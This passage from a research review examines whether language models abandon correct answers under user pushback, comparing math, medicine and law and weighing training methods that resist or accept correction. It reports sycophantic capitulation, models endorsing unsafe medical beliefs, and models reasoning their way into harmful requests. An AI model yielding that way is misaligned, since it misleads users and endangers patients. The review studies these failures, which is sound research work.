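Before training, they compared the model's internal state under each system prompt with its state under no system prompt, which they treat as its default persona. The further a prompt moved the model from this default, the narrower the habit it later learned. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They then reduced this distance by training a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. When they then trained it to agree with users under that prompt, the narrowness of the habit was 5.6 points instead of 26.0.

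These results can support either side. A developer who trains a model to resist pushback on math with no system prompt, or with a bland one, should expect the habit to spread to other prompts, while training under a prompt for an unusual character may produce a habit that doesn't spread. Zhao and colleagues varied the instructions but not the subject, so their results don't show whether the same pattern holds when the context is only implied by the conversation, as when a user moves from arithmetic to drug interactions.

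A small experiment bears on the earlier suggestion that blanket habits carry over more easily than judgment. Qwen3-14B learned to agree with users who shared its taste in fruit and to contradict those who didn't. When tested on philosophy questions, with film genres in place of fruit, it behaved much like the untrained model. When three quarters of the training examples were disagreements, the model failed to learn the rule but became less agreeable overall. Its agreement fell from 83.5% to 69.0% with users who shared its taste and from 72.0% to 67.0% with those who didn't.

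The conditional rule did not carry over to the new subject, although the blanket tendency did. Holding right answers and conceding wrong ones is also a conditional rule, so it may not carry over either, though whether an answer is right matters far more than a preference for limes. This is weak evidence, because each test condition had only 100 questions and the experiment changed both the subject and the kind of preference at once.

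### Equal math scores, unequal conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the effects of training on math carry over to general quality in open conversation. They started every run from Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time, and varied only which prompts and which reward they used.

The prompts were competition math problems, questions with known answers from several fields (mostly science and engineering, with some business, economics and history) and open-ended chat requests. The reward came from a verifier, which compared the final answer with the label, or from a reward model, which had no access to labels. The verifier was a simple program for math and a small model for the other fields, where it could match answers that were worded differently.

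AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model judge picks the trained model's response over a reference response. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for response length. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
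| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several fields, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several fields, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

A model trained on math with a verifier and one trained on chat with a reward model score almost the same on MATH500, at 79.8% and 79.2% respectively. On AlpacaEval 2, they score 29.9% and 61.2%, a 31-point difference in conversation that can't be seen in the math scores. For the same reason, a low rate of yielding to pushback in math can't substitute for measuring that rate in medicine.

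Still, a good deal carried over. Training on math raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3% to 29.9%, a gain 45% as large as the one from training on chat. On Arena-Hard, the gain was 71% as large. The coding score rose by 24 points, even though the math prompts contained almost no programming. But the score on a set of graduate-level science questions stayed at 43.4% after training on math with the verifier, although the set is small enough that a difference of a few points would mean little.

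The pattern held in several checks. On a model twice the size, training on math gave 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and training on chat gave 63.6%. With a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores were much lower, but chat was still higher, at 21.9% compared with 8.9% for math. The gap on Arena-Hard also remained after a correction for length and formatting.

Yin and colleagues' experiment shows that gains from checkable tasks can partly carry over to open conversation, though the shortfall can be large. But it did not test pushback. Every conversation had a single turn, and a judge's preference for a response doesn't show whether the model would defend it. The chat-trained model might be better at conversation and still give up its answer when first asked "Are you sure?"

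### Whether more varied training would help

A defender of transfer can reply that these limits come from narrow data. A model trained on math problems that all look alike may learn to respond to their appearance, but developers can vary the format, the wording and who is right. Murray and colleagues' results on invention questions support this. When they added examples of true claims with correct replies, the trained model rejected fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

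Recent work on reasoning also suggests that failures to generalize often come from how the model was trained. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 math problems with long, verified solutions. After one pass through the data, the gains outside math were small and some scores had fallen. After eight passes, its scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on code, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science and from 61.8% to 74.4% on MMLU-Pro. Training on short solutions of uneven quality to the same problems cut the coding score to 20.4%, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from the long solutions.

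A study that trains a small model briefly can therefore miss transfer that longer training would produce. This applies to Amjith and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model for only 150 steps, though they used reinforcement learning rather than example solutions.

Ren and colleagues also found that models were more willing to carry out harmful requests after training on the long math solutions. Signs of a model talking itself into answering, such as calling the request educational, appeared in 67.3% of responses, up from 6.3% before training. After training on the same problems without the exploratory working, the figure was 31.0%. A model can reason its way out of a right answer as well as a refusal, so long reasoning might help it recheck an answer under pushback but also help it find excuses to give the answer up.

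Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about variety in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Reinforcement learning on math problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Part of that gain may be superficial. About three of the ten points come from MMLU-Pro, where the model started at 9.2%, roughly what guessing among ten options would give. The model may already have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the expected form.

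Models that imitated one correct solution per problem generalized less well than the model trained by reinforcement learning. The difference disappeared when Hou and colleagues used as many solutions as reinforcement learning had, about 138,000, including wrong ones. Training on a mixture of solutions from two models did better than reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to rare solution methods, which larger sets are more likely to contain. More varied solutions to math problems therefore improved reasoning outside math, but the added variety did not extend to other fields or to what users say.

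The reply is easy to apply to pushback, up to a point. Developers could present the same calculation as an equation, a shopping list or a nurse's question about a dose, vary the wording of the objection, and have the user be right half the time. A program could still grade every answer. These variations should weaken any link between resistance and problems that look like math, and keep the model from learning that a challenge always means an error. Developers could also add exam questions from medicine, law and history, which have answer keys, to cover recalled facts.

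Yin and colleagues' results suggest that adding checkable questions helps only to a limited extent. Extending training from math to several fields, still with a verifier, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 29.9% to 35.1%. General-Reasoner, an existing model trained on 46 times as many questions of this kind, scored 30.3%. Reasoning ability carried over well from checkable tasks, but conversational quality carried over only in part. The value of more varied math training therefore depends on whether holding an answer under pushback is more like reasoning or more like conversation. It requires both, since the model has to judge whether the objection is sound and, if it isn't, be willing to tell the user so.

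## How often models give up correct answers in each field

If models defend an answer by working it out again, they should yield less in math than in fields that depend on recall, even without special training. This can be checked in three studies that put the same models under the same pressure in several fields. In each study, models yielded less on some kind of math than on law or medicine. The size of the difference varies widely, and part of the difference reflects how sure the models were before anyone objected.

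### Math compared with other fields

The broadest comparison, *PARROT* by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, covers 22 models and 13 subjects. It uses 1,302 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each was asked twice, once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert. The expert was a physician for medicine, a practicing attorney for law and a professor for math. The table shows how often four OpenAI models chose the wrong option the expert named.

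| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary math | 0% | 6% | 9% | 43% |
| High school math | 1% | 7% | 11% | 79% |
| College math | 2% | 9% | 14% | 89% |
| College medicine | 2% | 8% | 13% | 68% |
| Professional medicine | 4% | 9% | 14% | 76% |
| International law | 5% | 12% | 18% | 94% |
| Professional law | 8% | 13% | 19% | 93% |
| Obscure facts | 9% | 15% | 22% | 98% |

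All four models followed the expert more often in law than in medicine, but they did not consistently resist the expert more in math than in medicine. GPT-4 followed the expert on 89% of college math questions, more than in either medical subject and more than twice its rate in elementary math. The three newer models followed the expert about equally often in college math and medicine.

GPT-4 followed the expert 94% of the time in international law and 43% of the time in elementary math. Çelebi and colleagues present these results as a general pattern, but the 22 models followed the expert about 38% of the time on average across all subjects. The researchers also suggest that models defer more in law and medicine because people are expected to defer to attorneys and physicians. That doesn't explain why the models were most easily swayed on obscure facts, where the "expert" was only someone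 who had researched the topic.

The rates in the table also overstate how often GPT-5 gave in. It chose the expert's option on 47 of the 1,302 questions, but on 35 of these it had picked the same wrong option without pressure. On five more it switched from one wrong option to another, and it gave up a right answer on only seven. The three law subjects account for 18 of the 47 cases, so GPT-5 must have got at least 11 of those wrong without pressure. Much of its apparent tendency to give in on law questions therefore comes from a lack of legal knowledge.

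The unsupported-yielding rate avoids this problem because it includes only questions the model first answered correctly. Çelebi and colleagues' totals imply that GPT-5 gave up 0.8% of its correct answers, compared with 4.2% for GPT-4.1, 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 74.7% for GPT-4. The researchers don't break these figures down by subject.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions. They objected to every first answer, arguing for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The objections came in four strengths, from a flat denial to an argument with a citation and an invented abstract.

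When the objection followed the answer in the same conversation, 3.5% of algebra responses and about 27.5% of medical responses went from right to wrong. Both figures are shares of all responses, including those where the first answer was wrong. The published counts don't give the yielding rate itself, but they do give a minimum. Responses that went from wrong to right cannot have started from a right answer, so we can remove them from the denominator:

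- Algebra: 161 lost ÷ (4,552 responses − 2,412 corrected) = at least 7.5%
- Medicine: 858 lost ÷ (3,120 responses − 909 corrected) = at least 38.8%

The true rates could be higher, but algebra's could reach 38.8% only if no more than about one in eleven algebra responses started from a right answer, which seems unlikely for these models. So the difference between the fields is probably real, at least for the responses that Fanous and colleagues kept. They removed refusals and irrelevant replies, which left about 76% of the algebra responses but only 52% of the medical ones. GPT-4o graded the remaining responses, and it is harder to judge whether a paragraph of medical advice matches a reference answer than whether an equation does.

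The algebra results fit the idea that models recompute their answers when challenged. The models started from a wrong answer in at least 53% of algebra responses, but they rarely gave up a correct one. They went from right to wrong in 3.5% of responses when the objection came in the same conversation, and in 8.1% when it came in a separate message without the earlier conversation. Seeing its own working may therefore help a model defend an algebra answer. In medicine, the rate was about 27.5% either way.

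More recent models show a similar difference with images. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Small 4 and Grok 4.2 on questions about math figures, pathology images, clock faces and social stereotypes. They kept only the questions a model first answered correctly, then had the user assert a wrong answer in one of five ways, such as a flat statement or an appeal to authority. GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether a model's reasoning gave way to the user's claim, and Gemini 3 Flash decided when they disagreed. These three models also judged their own replies, but Islam and colleagues found no consistent sign that they favored themselves. A model's final answer nearly always matched its reasoning.

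The models accepted the wrong claim on 63.6% of pathology questions and 41.6% of math questions when it came with the question. When the claim came after the model's answer, as in ordinary pushback, the pathology rate rose to 71.1% and the rates for the other three kinds of question fell, so the gap between pathology and math grew from 22 points to at least 29. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim on 95.7% of pathology questions when it came after the answer, GPT-5.4-Mini on 86.8% and Gemini 3 Flash on 58.4%.

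The other two kinds of question don't fit a simple split between checkable and uncheckable fields. A clock reading has one exact answer, but the models gave way on 52.6% of clock questions when the claim came with the question. They gave way on only 15.9% of the stereotype questions, which involve no calculation. The clock result is less reliable because the models could read few of the clocks to begin with. Mistral Small 4 read one of the 62 correctly, and no model read more than 17.

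Which fields a model does best in also differs between models. Ma and colleagues found that one model gave up correct answers least often on their numerical reasoning dataset, but that dataset was among the worst for another model.

### Pressure in medical conversations

Two medical studies from 2026 show how much the kind of pressure affects how often models give up correct answers within one field, though neither study includes math.

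*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 800 questions from medical exams and research papers. When a model answered correctly, the user pressured it for three turns in one of four ways. The table shows how many of its correct answers GPT-4o had given up by the end.

| Pressure over three turns | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests to check the answer | 16.2% |
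| Claims that another answer is safer | 58.1% |
| Plausible but false physiological arguments | 63.1% |
| Disagreement from a "Chief of Medicine" | 96.2% |

Only the repeated requests clearly count as bare pushback in the sense used here. With the four kinds of pressure combined, GPT-4o kept 41.5% of its right answers. It would have appeared to have almost no resistance in medicine if tested only with the chief of medicine, and to be fairly firm if tested only with "Are you sure?" A math rate from one study therefore can't be safely compared with a medical rate from another unless both used the same pressure.

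Medical knowledge also didn't predict how often models kept their correct answers under pushback. GPT-4o first answered 97.9% of the questions correctly, the highest share of the nine models. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, answered 82.0% correctly but kept 80.4% of its correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 both kept more than 86%. Llama-3.1-8B kept only 1.6%, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medicine, kept 7.2%.

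Exam questions are unlike most conversations between patients and assistants. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a patient wants the model to endorse an unsafe belief, such as one about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen. The patient first asks about the belief, then appeals to personal experience, then to friends and family, then to articles or videos, and finally demands agreement.

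Joy and Farhan ran these conversations with 20 models under four different instructions. After the patient's first message, 84.3% of replies were safe and 5.9% agreed with the unsafe belief. Agreement rose to 58.5% when the patient cited personal experience. It fell to 39.0% when the patient cited friends and family, mainly because more replies became ambiguous. In the last two turns, it rose to 73.4% and then 75.7%.

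These percentages are shares of all replies, but they also give a minimum for the yielding rate. By the fifth turn, 75.7% of conversations had reached unsafe agreement. At most 15.7 points of that can come from conversations that didn't start with a safe reply. The other 60 points must come from the 84.3% that did, so at least 71% of safe first replies had turned into unsafe agreement.

Of 20 models tested with insistent patients, GPT-5.4-Mini did best, agreeing with the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its replies. It still agreed at least once in half of its conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed in 66.1% of replies and at least once in 94.7% of conversations. In Islam and colleagues' test, however, GPT-5.4-Mini gave up most of its correct answers to pathology questions. The two studies count failures differently, but a gap this large suggests that medicine is too broad a category for a single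 rate of giving up correct answers.

The effect of longer reasoning varied by model. With reasoning turned on or set higher, GPT-OSS-20B held out for an average of 1.8 more turns before its first unsafe reply and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 0.3 more, while Phi-4-Mini gave in 0.4 turns earlier. An explicit instruction to avoid sycophancy reduced unsafe agreement across all 20 models from 58.0% to 43.9% of replies.

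### Yielding because the model was unsure

A model can give up correct answers more often in medicine than in math even if objections affect it equally in both fields. In Yao and colleagues' terms, the push must match the lead to change an answer, and the lead can be smaller in medicine while the push is the same.

In an invented example, every objection has a push of 2. The model has 100 right answers in each field, some with a lead of 4 and others with a lead of 1.

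| Field | Answers with a lead of 4 | Answers with a lead of 1 | Yielding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Medicine | 40 | 60 | 60% |

The model yields three times as often in medicine only because it is less sure of its medical answers. Whether training on math pushback would help in medicine therefore depends on what the training changes. If it reduced the push to 0.5 in every field, the model would keep all its correct answers in both math and medicine. If it only made the model surer of its math answers, the yielding rate in medicine would stay at 60%.

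Many of the right answers to Islam and colleagues' pathology questions may have been lucky guesses. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing gives the right answer half the time, and the five models averaged 60% before any pressure. A model that knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 20% right from knowledge and 40% by luck, so two thirds of its right answers would be guesses. The models averaged 57% on the math questions. If those had five options each, the same calculation makes only about a fifth of the right answers guesses.

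Some right first answers are lucky guesses. In pathology, a model that gave up every guess and kept every answer it knew would lose about 67% of its right answers. That is more than the 63.6% Islam and colleagues observed when the claim was presented with the question, so guessing alone could explain the difference from math.

Guessing can't explain everything, however. By the same estimate, about 60% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers in pathology were guesses, but the model gave up 95.7% of all its right answers there when the claim came after its answer. So it must also have given up most of the answers it knew. The estimate is crude, because a model can be partly sure of an answer, but it would have to be far off to change that conclusion.

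Islam and colleagues also looked at the 126 questions that all five models had answered correctly, which should include fewer lucky guesses. The models gave up correct answers less often on these questions. Gemini 3 Flash's rate, for example, fell from 17.9% to 6.0% when the claim came with the question. This fits the idea that models give up answers because they are uncertain. But half of the 126 questions were about stereotypes, where the models gave up answers least often anyway, so the rate would be lower on this set even if certainty had no effect.

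Models also seem to give up answers they know. Xiao and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly with matching reasoning. GPT-4o answered 97.9% of them correctly again at the start of the pressure test, so lucky guesses were probably rare. It then gave up 58.5% of these answers under pressure.

Çelebi and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4. They measured its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Accuracy on a set of right answers is 100%, so the error is how far average confidence fell below 100%. The error was 1.8% for the right answers GPT-4 kept and 10.2% for those it gave up for the expert's answer, so its average confidence was about 98% in the first group and still about 90% in the second. These figures may overstate its confidence, since it wrote an explanation along with each answer.

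In one example, GPT-4 correctly explained that a ring, a structure in algebra, doesn't need a multiplicative identity. When a supposed math professor disagreed, it deferred to the professor's expertise and claimed that advanced textbooks supported the wrong answer. It had just given the right reason, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it changed its answer.

Islam and colleagues tried to restore correct answers that models had given up under all five kinds of pressure. They replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the pressure, then had it answer again with the user's claim still present. Across three models, this restored 79.2% of the answers in math but only 31.4% in pathology.

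The math result shows that models often change their answers because their reasoning shifts toward the user's claim, and that the original derivation is usually enough to prevent this. The pathology result has two possible explanations. Many of the original answers may have been guesses with little reasoning to support them, or the models may defer to the user about what an image shows even when their own reasoning is sound. The experiment can't distinguish between these.

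A better comparison would group correct answers by how confident the model was before the objection, then compare fields within each group. If the model gave up 30% of the answers it had held with 90% confidence in both math and medicine, the overall difference between the fields would come from differences in confidence. If it gave up 10% in math and 50% in medicine, something about medicine other than the model's confidence would make it yield. Çelebi and colleagues recorded answer probabilities for most of their models but didn't adjust for them when comparing subjects. Yao and colleagues grouped answers by confidence but combined the subjects.

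When a model gives up a correct medical answer, it makes little difference to the patient whether the model was unsure or knew the answer and gave in, since the advice gets worse either way. The cause matters more to developers. If the model was unsure, it needs better medical knowledge or needs to admit doubt, and training on math pushback provides neither. That training is more likely to help if the model knew the answer.

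### Law, history and science

The evidence on law is much thinner than on medicine. Çelebi and colleagues used 270 multiple-choice questions across three law subjects, and the expert in them makes a claim but gives no argument. In a real dispute about a contract, a user would more likely quote a clause or mention a similar case. A model might keep its multiple-choice answer when an attorney simply asserts a different one, but still drop it when someone cites a statute and misinterprets it.

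Science has slightly more. Çelebi and colleagues also gave three models 100 graduate-level science questions without answer options, and another model graded the replies.

| Model | Right without the false claim | Right with it | Followed the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 44% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 61% | 14% |

GPT-5 followed the false claim on 14% of these science questions, compared with 3.6% of the MMLU questions, but its accuracy didn't fall. The science questions were also much harder for it than the MMLU questions, 92% of which it had answered correctly. Its higher rate therefore doesn't show that it gives up more right answers in science. Lee's test on school science does count the right answers that models give up, but it doesn't compare science with math.

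Çelebi and colleagues' 13 subjects don't include history, and the other studies that compare fields don't cover it either. Even questions about dates and treaties would help test whether models keep correct math answers because they can recompute them. If a model gave up the correct date of the Treaty of Utrecht but kept its correct answer to a sum, that would support this explanation, provided the model had been equally confident in both answers.

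Most of these tests also rely on answer keys. Joy and Farhan's test is the closest to real advice because the models reply freely to a patient, but it covers only topics with clear public health guidance. Their results show how often models abandon settled advice, but not what a model does when a patient disputes one of three plausible diagnoses or when two lawyers read the same statute differently.

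A model may be less sure of its answer to an open question, which would make it give up that answer more often. It may also hedge its first answer, so that a user's objection changes the emphasis without reversing the answer. A patient could then miss an important warning, and none of these tests would count that as a failure.

### Differences between fields and the effect of training

The comparisons between math and other fields test finished models once, so they can show a difference between fields but not its cause. None of them shows how training on math pushback would affect models' resistance to pushback in the other fields.

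A model relapses when it holds its answers in the field where it was trained but gives them up in another. Suppose a model trained to resist pushback in math gives up 10% of its right answers in math and 45% in medicine. Whether this is a relapse depends on the rates before training, as the following invented figures show.

| Rates before training | Math | Medicine | What the training did |
|---|---|---|---|
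| Case A | 40% | 45% | No transfer to medicine |
| Case B | 40% | 75% | Full transfer, from a worse starting point |
| Case C | 40% | 30% | Made medicine worse |

The model is equally unreliable in medicine in all three cases, but a developer would need to respond differently to each. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know how often the model gives up correct answers in each of the two fields, before and after training.

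Two studies compare models before and after training, but neither reports the effect by subject. Çelebi and colleagues found that two small Qwen3.5 models trained as assistants followed the false expert's claim less often than their base versions did, by 12.6 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 27.3 points in the 2-billion-parameter model. Yao and colleagues found that similar training made models yield more to bare pushback. Both studies can be right if deferring to a claim made before the model answers and giving way in conversation afterward are separate tendencies.

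Joy and Farhan tested Google's Gemma 3 and MedGemma, a version of Gemma adapted for medical use. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma agreed with unsafe beliefs in 47.6% of replies, compared with 61.4% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. However, clearly safe replies rose only from 24.4% to 32.2%, because ambiguous replies also became more common. There is no matching test in math.

Xiao and colleagues tested models in two areas before and after training, but they trained on medicine instead of math. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on examples in which DeepSeek-R1 kept correct diagnoses under pressure. After training, the share of correct medical answers that Llama gave up after three turns fell from 98.5% to 0.2%, and Qwen's share fell from 19.6% to 0.1%.

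They then tested resistance to misinformation on four sets of general questions, which the training had not covered. The table shows the share of correct answers the models kept.

| General question set | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, first set | 25% | 63% | 38 points |
| Natural Questions, second set | 40% | 72% | 32 points |
| TruthfulQA | 50% | 86% | 36 points |
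| BoolQ | 37% | 69% | 32 points |

Resistance learned on medical questions therefore carried over to general facts. It is unclear how fully, because the results for general questions aren't identified as Llama's or Qwen3-4B's. A gain of 32 to 38 points would be about a third of Llama's improvement in medicine, but far more than Qwen3-4B's. Medicine and general facts both depend largely on recall, so resistance may carry over more easily between them than from calculation to recall.

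When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama only on DeepSeek-R1's correct first answers, without the arguments that followed, it kept 6.4% of its right answers in medicine, up from 1.6%. The full training, which included those arguments, raised this to 99.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on pressure rather than from better medical reasoning, as one would expect if resistance carries over between fields.

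The trained model also became harder to correct. When it had been wrong and the user gave valid clinical evidence, it accepted the correction 59.7% of the time. A model trained with PBT, an earlier method meant to balance resisting and accepting persuasion, accepted 78.4% of such corrections but kept only 61.4% of its right answers under pressure. Xiao and colleagues tested corrections only in medicine, so some of the gain on general facts could come from the model rejecting objections whether or not they are right.

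## Why the right moment to concede differs between fields

Resistance to pushback learned on math could carry over fully to every other field and still do harm. How often a model should keep a disputed answer depends on how often it is right in that field. If a model is right 95% of the time in algebra but 70% of the time in some branch of medicine, the same level of resistance can help in algebra and do harm in medicine.

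### How much an objection should count

An objection is evidence against an answer only if users object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information, gives the strength of that evidence. The share of answers that are right and draw an objection is the share that are right times the rate at which users object to right answers. The same product for wrong answers gives the share that are wrong and draw an objection. Dividing the first product by the second gives:

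- Odds after an objection = odds before it × (objection rate for right answers ÷ objection rate for wrong answers)

The odds are the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that users object to 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1/3. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers.

| | 95% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
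|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users dispute | 95 | 70 |
| Wrong answers that users dispute | 15 | 90 |
| Chance that a disputed answer is right | 86% | 44% |

The formula gives the same results. At 95% accuracy, the odds fall from 19 to 6.3, a probability of 86%. At 70%, they fall from 2.33 to 0.78, or 44%.

In the less accurate field, a disputed answer is more likely wrong than right, but this alone doesn't justify adopting the user's alternative, which may be wrong too. If the model keeps all 160 disputed answers, 70 are right. If it always switches, it is right only when the user's alternative is correct, which is possible only in the other 90 cases. Switching is better only if the alternative is right in more than 70 of those 90 cases, or 78%. If the alternative is right in half of them, switching leaves 45 right answers instead of 70. In that case, the model should keep its answer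 and lower its stated confidence from 70% to 44%.

When a model's accuracy is 44%, whether it should switch answers after an objection depends on the form of the question. It should switch on a yes-or-no question, because the alternative is right whenever the first answer is wrong. An open diagnosis may have a dozen candidates, so the user's suggestion could easily be wrong too. At 95% accuracy, the model shouldn't switch on an objection alone in either case.

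This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a real interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen is 20 times as bad as giving a needless warning, the model should keep its warning as long as the warning has more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being right.

The ratio of objections to right answers to objections to wrong ones probably also differs between fields. A student with an answer key objects mostly to wrong answers. A patient who wants a painkiller may object to good advice as readily as to bad, which makes the ratio 1, and the objection should then change nothing. Training methods also differ in this ratio. Chung and colleagues' multi-attempt training challenges only wrong answers, so the ratio is zero and conceding is always correct. Abbasloo and Cheng challenge every answer, so an objection carries no information by itself and only its argument can help. A model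 that learns either pattern on math could be poorly prepared for users who object at other rates.

### How models respond to an objection and to an alternative

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the objection separately from the alternative answer that often comes with it. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received different follow-up messages to the same first answers.

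| User's follow-up | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with the answer | 8 | 2 |
| Objects without an alternative | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |

The model adopted the right answer in 70% of the cases where it could have corrected itself, but it also gave up 65% of its right answers when presented with a wrong one. It apparently did little to distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

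Objections that offered no alternative answer did the most harm for the least benefit, because the model gave up 60% of its right answers and corrected only 15% of its wrong ones. If switching has a 15% chance of finding the right answer, and users again object to right answers a third as often as to wrong ones, switching improves accuracy only when fewer than about 31% of the first answers were right. Accuracy is rarely that low in fields where people would want to use an assistant. An objection without an alternative is therefore rarely a good reason to change an answer, though it can be a good reason to express more doubt.

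But models don't reliably express doubt for the right reasons. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 10 points out of 100 when the user either asked again or agreed. It fell by 16 points when the user objected without offering another answer, so most of that drop had nothing to do with the objection. Other models showed no consistent drop. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly, but also on 62% of those it had twice answered correctly.

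Instructing models to resist users can lead to the same kind of excessive doubt. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three Chinese models on 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from search queries and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. When the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and 18.4% to "uncertain". An instruction to judge the facts independently raised Qwen's accuracy by as much as 7.2 points but didn't improve DeepSeek's or Doubao's. In some settings, the instruction changed right answers to "uncertain".

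These users stated their beliefs before the model answered, so the results don't directly measure how models respond to pushback. They do show why a fall in agreement with false beliefs can be misleading. A model that switches to "uncertain" when it should still be 86% sure no longer agrees with the false claim, but it also withholds useful advice.

### Training models to hold and to update

The most direct evidence that holding firm and updating interfere with each other comes from Ma and colleagues. They used questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), little-known people and places (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and math word problems (AQuA). They measured unsupported yielding by having the user name a wrong answer and ask "Are you sure?", and rational updating by supplying a correct reference note.

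Before training, the average yielding rate was 70.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 73.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, 49.9% for Gemma-3-4B and 17.1% for Qwen3-8B. The models corrected between 53.7% and 64.1% of their wrong answers after reading a note.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply in a pair more likely relative to the other. They trained one version to keep right answers under pressure, another to correct wrong answers after evidence, and a third on both sets of pairs. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the change in yielding, which should be negative, followed by the change in updating, which should be positive, both in percentage points.

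| Question set | Trained to hold | Trained to update | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6, +0.1 | +20.7, +7.8 | −20.8, +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9, +9.6 | −26.4, +11.5 | −46.9, +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9, −53.7 | +4.2, −12.5 | −26.4, +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9, −18.3 | +11.7, +15.0 | +11.1, +7.3 |

The largest loss in the table, mentioned earlier, was on EX-FEVER after training to hold. Before training, on a separate set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 91.2% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 79.9% of its wrong ones after evidence. If its rates on the test questions were similar before training, the trained model still gave up about 58% and corrected only about 26%.

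Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose users respond to every right answer with pressure and every wrong answer with evidence, and that the EX-FEVER changes apply in every field. At 95% accuracy, training the model to hold its answers saves 31 right answers per hundred questions and loses 3 corrections. At 50% accuracy, it saves 16 and loses 27. The gains and losses are equal at 62%, which is almost exactly Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on these claims. The same training would therefore help users in fields where the model's accuracy is above 62% and harm them in fields where it is lower.

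After the model was trained to hold its answers under pushback, its rate of updating on AquA math problems fell by 18.3 points when a neutral note gave the correct working, but by 53.2 points when the user presented that working as their own. The model seems to have learned to discount the user even when the user was right and had shown every step.

Training models to hold their answers reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets, and in 9 of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse. The other four combinations all involve Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training. It yielded more on every question set after training, by 4.5 to 17.4 points.

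Training on both kinds of pairs did better. Yielding and both measures of updating improved in 9 of 16 combinations, but at least one of the three got worse in the other seven. Llama-3.1-8B improved on all three factual sets, but its rate of yielding in math rose by 11.1 points, so training that works for recalled facts may not work for calculation.

All the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so these results don't measure transfer. They show that resisting pushback and updating an answer can conflict even when the subject stays the same. The reference notes were always correct and relevant, which makes updating easier than it would be with real users.

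An earlier paper, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), reported more encouraging results. It introduced PBT, which Xiao and colleagues later used as a comparison. Two models discussed trivia questions in dialogues that branched at each turn, and each reply earned credit for the right answers it contained or led to. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then trained models on pairs of better and worse replies, with equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting persuasion. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

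| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
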